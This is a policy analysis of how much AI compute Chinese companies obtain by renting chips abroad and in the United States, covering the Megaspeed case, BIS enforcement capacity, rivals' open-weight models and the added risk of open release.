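IAPS calculates that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent in 2026. That implies China otherwise has about 1.1 million, which looks too low once smuggled chips are included. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which puts that total near 2 million. Renting would therefore add about a third, which is still a large increase but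 much less than the 60 percent that supporters of the Remote Access Security Act can quote from IAPS.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates the total from how many chips China's AI industry would need for the work it does. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. It then allows for idle time, adds 128,000 for training and assumes that 20 percent of all the chips China owns or rents are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. A colleague who counted chips, including rented ones, got 2.7 million.

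The match depends on the assumption that 20 percent of the chips are working. At 10 percent, the demand estimate rises to 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it falls to 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle time twice, because ChinaTalk allows for idle chips before it divides by the share that are working. Dividing only the busy chips by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million.

### The reported deals

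Most of the known rentals are in Southeast Asia. Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to a *Financial Times* report that TechSpot summarizes. The newspaper's sources said training had shifted steadily offshore after Washington tightened controls on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025.

Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment analysis that suggested Chinese companies prefer third countries, gives figures for two other customers. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent had a $1.2 billion arrangement with the Japanese provider Datasection. In a larger deal, ByteDance and a company called Aolani Cloud planned to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in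 Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

The table counts each Blackwell chip in these deals as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, the rate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

| Customer | Provider or location | Reported chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesian data center | About 2,300 | 5,750 | In use, according to press reports |
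| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 | Contract reported |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 | 90,000 | Plan reported; mostly not installed by March 2026 |

The ByteDance plan shows that a total can depend heavily on chips that are not yet running. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, but an Aolani spokesperson said the company was operating about $100 million worth, according to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). That is about 4 percent of the plan. Even if Aolani has since installed all the planned hardware, the three deals total about 133,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of King's lower bound.

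Tan uses the INF Tech case to question how much any one rental matters, arguing that 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This seems too dismissive. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. INF Tech's chips could do the same work in about 20 days. ChinaTalk suspects that DeepSeek understated the total and raises it by half, which would increase the time to 30 days. A frontier model in late 2026 needs far more computation than V3 did, and laboratories also need chips for experiments, but a start-up with a cluster this size can still train a serious model from scratch.

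### How much is in the United States

There is much less evidence about rentals like the Shanghai company's in Virginia. The Information, a technology news outlet, cited two people with knowledge of the arrangement when it reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States. It also reported that China Telecom had sought a similar deal, and that Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about chips for their own American data centers. It did not report how many chips were involved in any of these cases.

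The only published estimate, from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, is that US data centers supply about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. Thirteen percent of King's lower bound would be about 87,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is rough because it combines estimates from two sources, but it suggests that the US channel, which the November 2026 rule leaves open, is much smaller than the overseas one and still too large to ignore. Customers cut off abroad could also switch to US data centers, which is why Tan argues for closing both channels at once.

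### What China can make at home

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, and Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the 13 percent figure is right, Chinese companies rent about that much computing power in the United States alone. King's lower bound for all rentals is about eight times Horinger's capacity.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the buildings' cooling units and estimate how much heat they could remove. They concluded that the four buildings built for AI chips could supply 286 megawatts of power to computers. Three of the four appeared to be running. From Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, they estimated that the buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips. Their 90 percent confidence interval runs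 from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger's computing capacity could be half their central estimate or nearly twice it.

They estimate that Horinger has about 7 percent as much computing capacity as Colossus 2, a SpaceX data center in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on November 27, 2026, lists about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at the site, which would lower Horinger's figure to about 5.5 percent.

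Huawei's total sales are a better comparison than a single site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Those chips provide about as much computing power as 689,000 H100s, which is almost the same as King's lower bound for rentals. Renting may therefore give Chinese developers as much computing power as all of those 910Cs, and on better chips. Access to better chips matters most for training because, according to ChinaTalk, China may have plenty of chips for running models but still lack the best ones it needs to train the next generation.

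Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

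### Megaspeed

The official record contains limited facts about the Megaspeed case, which is often cited as proof that Chinese companies abuse overseas data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce began investigating the Singapore company in 2024 for possible export violations. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

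On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were diverting advanced chips or would do so, and set a presumption of denial for all items subject to the EAR. BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026).

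Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and Alice Huang since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Huang left the company in August 2025, and that Singapore's government says its investigation of Huang is not about espionage.

The figures for the size of the business are allegations. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline published with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts Nvidia's sales to China through this connection at more than $7 billion. The two figures may measure different things.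 At the ByteDance plan's price per chip, $7 billion would buy about 100,000 B200s, more than the three deals in the table combined.

The public record does not show the most important fact for the dispute about cloud computing, which is whether Megaspeed's chips went to China without a license, stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to use over a network, or both. If chips went to China without a license, somebody broke existing law, and a rule on rentals would not have been needed to stop it. If Chinese customers used chips in Southeast Asia remotely, the rentals may well have been lawful until November 2026.

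### What a provider can see

Tan writes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they are technically able to. Without opening a customer's files, a provider can see how many chips the customer uses, for how long, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. A provider can often use these signs to tell training from everyday use, because a large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks with heavy traffic among them, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with its users.

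A cloud provider cannot tell what a model is for from the customer's pattern of computing use, because a language model for a bank and one for an intelligence agency can produce much the same pattern. A customer can also encrypt its data on the server, and chips such as the H100 can keep the data protected during processing. The provider can then see how many chips the customer is using but not what they are running.

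Identity checks have a different weakness, because a customer can rent chips through several newly created companies. Suppose the Shanghai company wants to rent 1,500 H100s in Malaysia. Its associates in Singapore set up three companies, each with a local director, a bank account and genuine registration papers, and each company rents 500 chips. All three pass an identity check because their papers are real. Each has about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the November rule's threshold, although the real customer has three times that much. Engineers in Shanghai log in through a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from Singapore.

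A careful provider could still notice that the three customers pay from related accounts or that their machines constantly exchange data. The scheme works better if the companies rent from different providers, but then the chips have to communicate over slower connections, which wastes some of their computing power. So shell companies are a bigger problem for rules that depend on who the customer is than for a provider that looks for unusually large jobs.

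A 2023 *Financial Times* report, summarized in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, said that Chinese surveillance companies under US sanctions were getting restricted chips through cloud providers, rental deals with third parties and subsidiaries. One of them, the voice recognition company iFlytek, had been renting Nvidia A100s while on the Entity List. Renting the chips did not necessarily break the law, which partly explains why people were willing to describe it to reporters.

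### What BIS can enforce

BIS is small for the work it has to do. Congress gave it about $191 million for all its operations in the 2024 fiscal year, and it had fewer than 600 employees. In 2023 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Those figures are old, and the workload has since grown. BIS now has to license advanced chips for five more countries and judge who is renting them everywhere else. Tan notes that the Government Accountability Office had already found that hardware controls alone strained BIS's resources, and expects cloud providers to do most of the work of checking their customers.

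Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate of the total is more than twice that. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security missed so many physical chips, it will probably also miss many logins to cloud services.

Limited money and staff do not explain every delay, though. Seventeen months passed between the inspection of Megaspeed and its Entity List designation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report about Nvidia's role in the delay, while EconoTimes reports that Commerce paused at the Justice Department's request. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, says that BIS reportedly held up the designation for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.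 If that is right, someone chose to delay the designation even though BIS had the information and staff to act.

### Leverage, visibility and rivals' models

Opponents of a ban say that letting Chinese companies rent chips through the cloud keeps them dependent on the United States, which could threaten to cut them off later and might meanwhile learn what they are building. Supporters answer that the companies are using the rented chips to train models that compete with American ones.

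Rhodium Group modeled how the two approaches would affect the gap in AI computing power, measured as the total in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer Chinese rentals to large American cloud companies | 7× | 5× | 3× |
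| Enforce strict controls on rentals and smuggling, and end H200 sales to China | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Strict controls leave a wider gap in every column, but they include two measures besides the limit on renting, so the table does not show how much the limit would achieve alone. The result also depends on whether a ban would spur China to make more chips. If strict controls turned slow growth into quick growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5×, the same as under the permissive policy with slow growth.

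There is good reason to doubt that a ban would have so large an effect before 2030, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company put off selling AI chips abroad for that reason. More demand from companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips would not give Huawei the memory it needs to make more chips. The shortage also weakens, at least for now, the warning that strict rules would push Malaysian or Indonesian data centers to Chinese chips. Tan's longer-term concern, that these countries might adopt Chinese technical standards along with the chips, is harder to dismiss.

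The leverage argument has some support from recent history. Tan writes that the Trump administration kept its access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending new export controls. But China had restricted those exports after the United States imposed large tariffs and extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets and could restrict exports again. Tan also observes that the United States can cut off cloud access only once. Threatening to do so requires the legal power to carry out the threat, and BIS's power over servers in Virginia is doubtful. Opponents of a ban therefore have a reason to want the Remote Access Security Act, so that BIS could hold the power in reserve. Rhodium Group similarly treats closing unregulated remote access as a precondition for either policy.

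The claim about visibility is much harder to test, because no public evidence shows what intelligence agencies have learned from Chinese cloud customers, and agencies are unlikely to publish it. US surveillance law lets the government collect intelligence about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so renting servers in Virginia could reveal something about a Chinese developer. A Malaysian operator's customers are harder to reach this way, and most known rentals are with foreign operators. Companies with something to hide also have the most reason to avoid American servers, so the government would tend to see the least sensitive projects.

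The evidence is fairly strong that renting helps Chinese companies train competitive models, because reported rentals rival Huawei's output and the companies use them for their newest models. The evidence for the claim about leverage is modest, and there is almost no public evidence for the claim about visibility. The evidence lacks a count of the chip-hours that Chinese-owned customers use, broken down by country and by training versus everyday use. Cloud companies could supply most of this data from their billing records if they knew who owned their customers.

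### American and Chinese open models

As of late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed American models by some months. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had packed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. A BIS license requirement for posting weights would apply to American laboratories but not to the company that released K3.

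A license requirement would do little about an American open model weaker than the Chinese ones already online, but it could delay access to a stronger one. Suppose a California laboratory wants to post a model that is eight months ahead of the best Chinese open model at breaking into computer networks. Denying the license would protect network owners for about eight months, which could be valuable if they used the time to fix weaknesses. Most American open releases, however, are behind the leading Chinese models, so a control would matter mainly if an American laboratory decided to post a model nearly as capable as its best closed ones.

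The two channels are connected because Alibaba trains models on rented chips in Southeast Asia and has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. Limits on renting could therefore slow development of the best open models more than limits on American publishers would, though nobody has measured by how much. That effect may shrink as Chinese hardware improves. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train them.

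American companies also help Chinese open models reach users. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the chips and cloud services behind America's lead help those models spread. If BIS stopped American laboratories from posting their weights but did not restrict this hosting, customers of American clouds could choose a Chinese model instead.

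### After a developer withdraws a model

Several developers have tried to limit or withdraw model weights, but copies have generally survived. In February 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download, and Meta's later takedown requests did not stop them from circulating. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because the team had skipped a safety test. Users had already made copies, which they reposted. When Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, users kept the model available.

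These are well-known cases of popular models, and people may have lost track of less popular ones. They also show that a determined person can find a copy, but not how many people give up. Withdrawal probably has more effect on very large models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in eight H100s. Most people would have to use a hosted version of such a model, and a host can remove it. But a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group could rent or buy the hardware.

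### What open release adds to risk

Attackers can misuse closed models too, so the relevant question is how much more harm an open release makes possible. The main difference is that a company hosting a closed model can detect misuse and cut off access. In a 2025 case, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the targets. No company could have done this if the hackers had been running an open model on their own machines.

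Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. To test the risk before releasing the open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and was at most slightly better at biology than open models already available. The test is useful evidence that this one release added little risk, although OpenAI ran it and wanted to release the model. It provides little evidence about a model released in late 2026 with much stronger hacking abilities.

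Developers may be able to reduce the risk before release. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models without text about biological threats. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than models with earlier safeguards had. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in a prompt. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model that writes good software has learned much of what a hacker needs.

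Open models help defenders too, as Hugging Face found after the July 2026 break-in, but one example does not show whether they help defenders more than attackers overall.

The evidence fairly strongly supports the claim that a control on American developers alone would do little when their models are no better than those already online. A control might prevent some harm for a limited time if an American model were well ahead of every foreign open model, but the evidence is too thin to say how much. The most helpful measurements would be how long foreign developers take to match each dangerous ability in an open model, and how often attackers succeed with open models when a closed model's provider would have stopped them.
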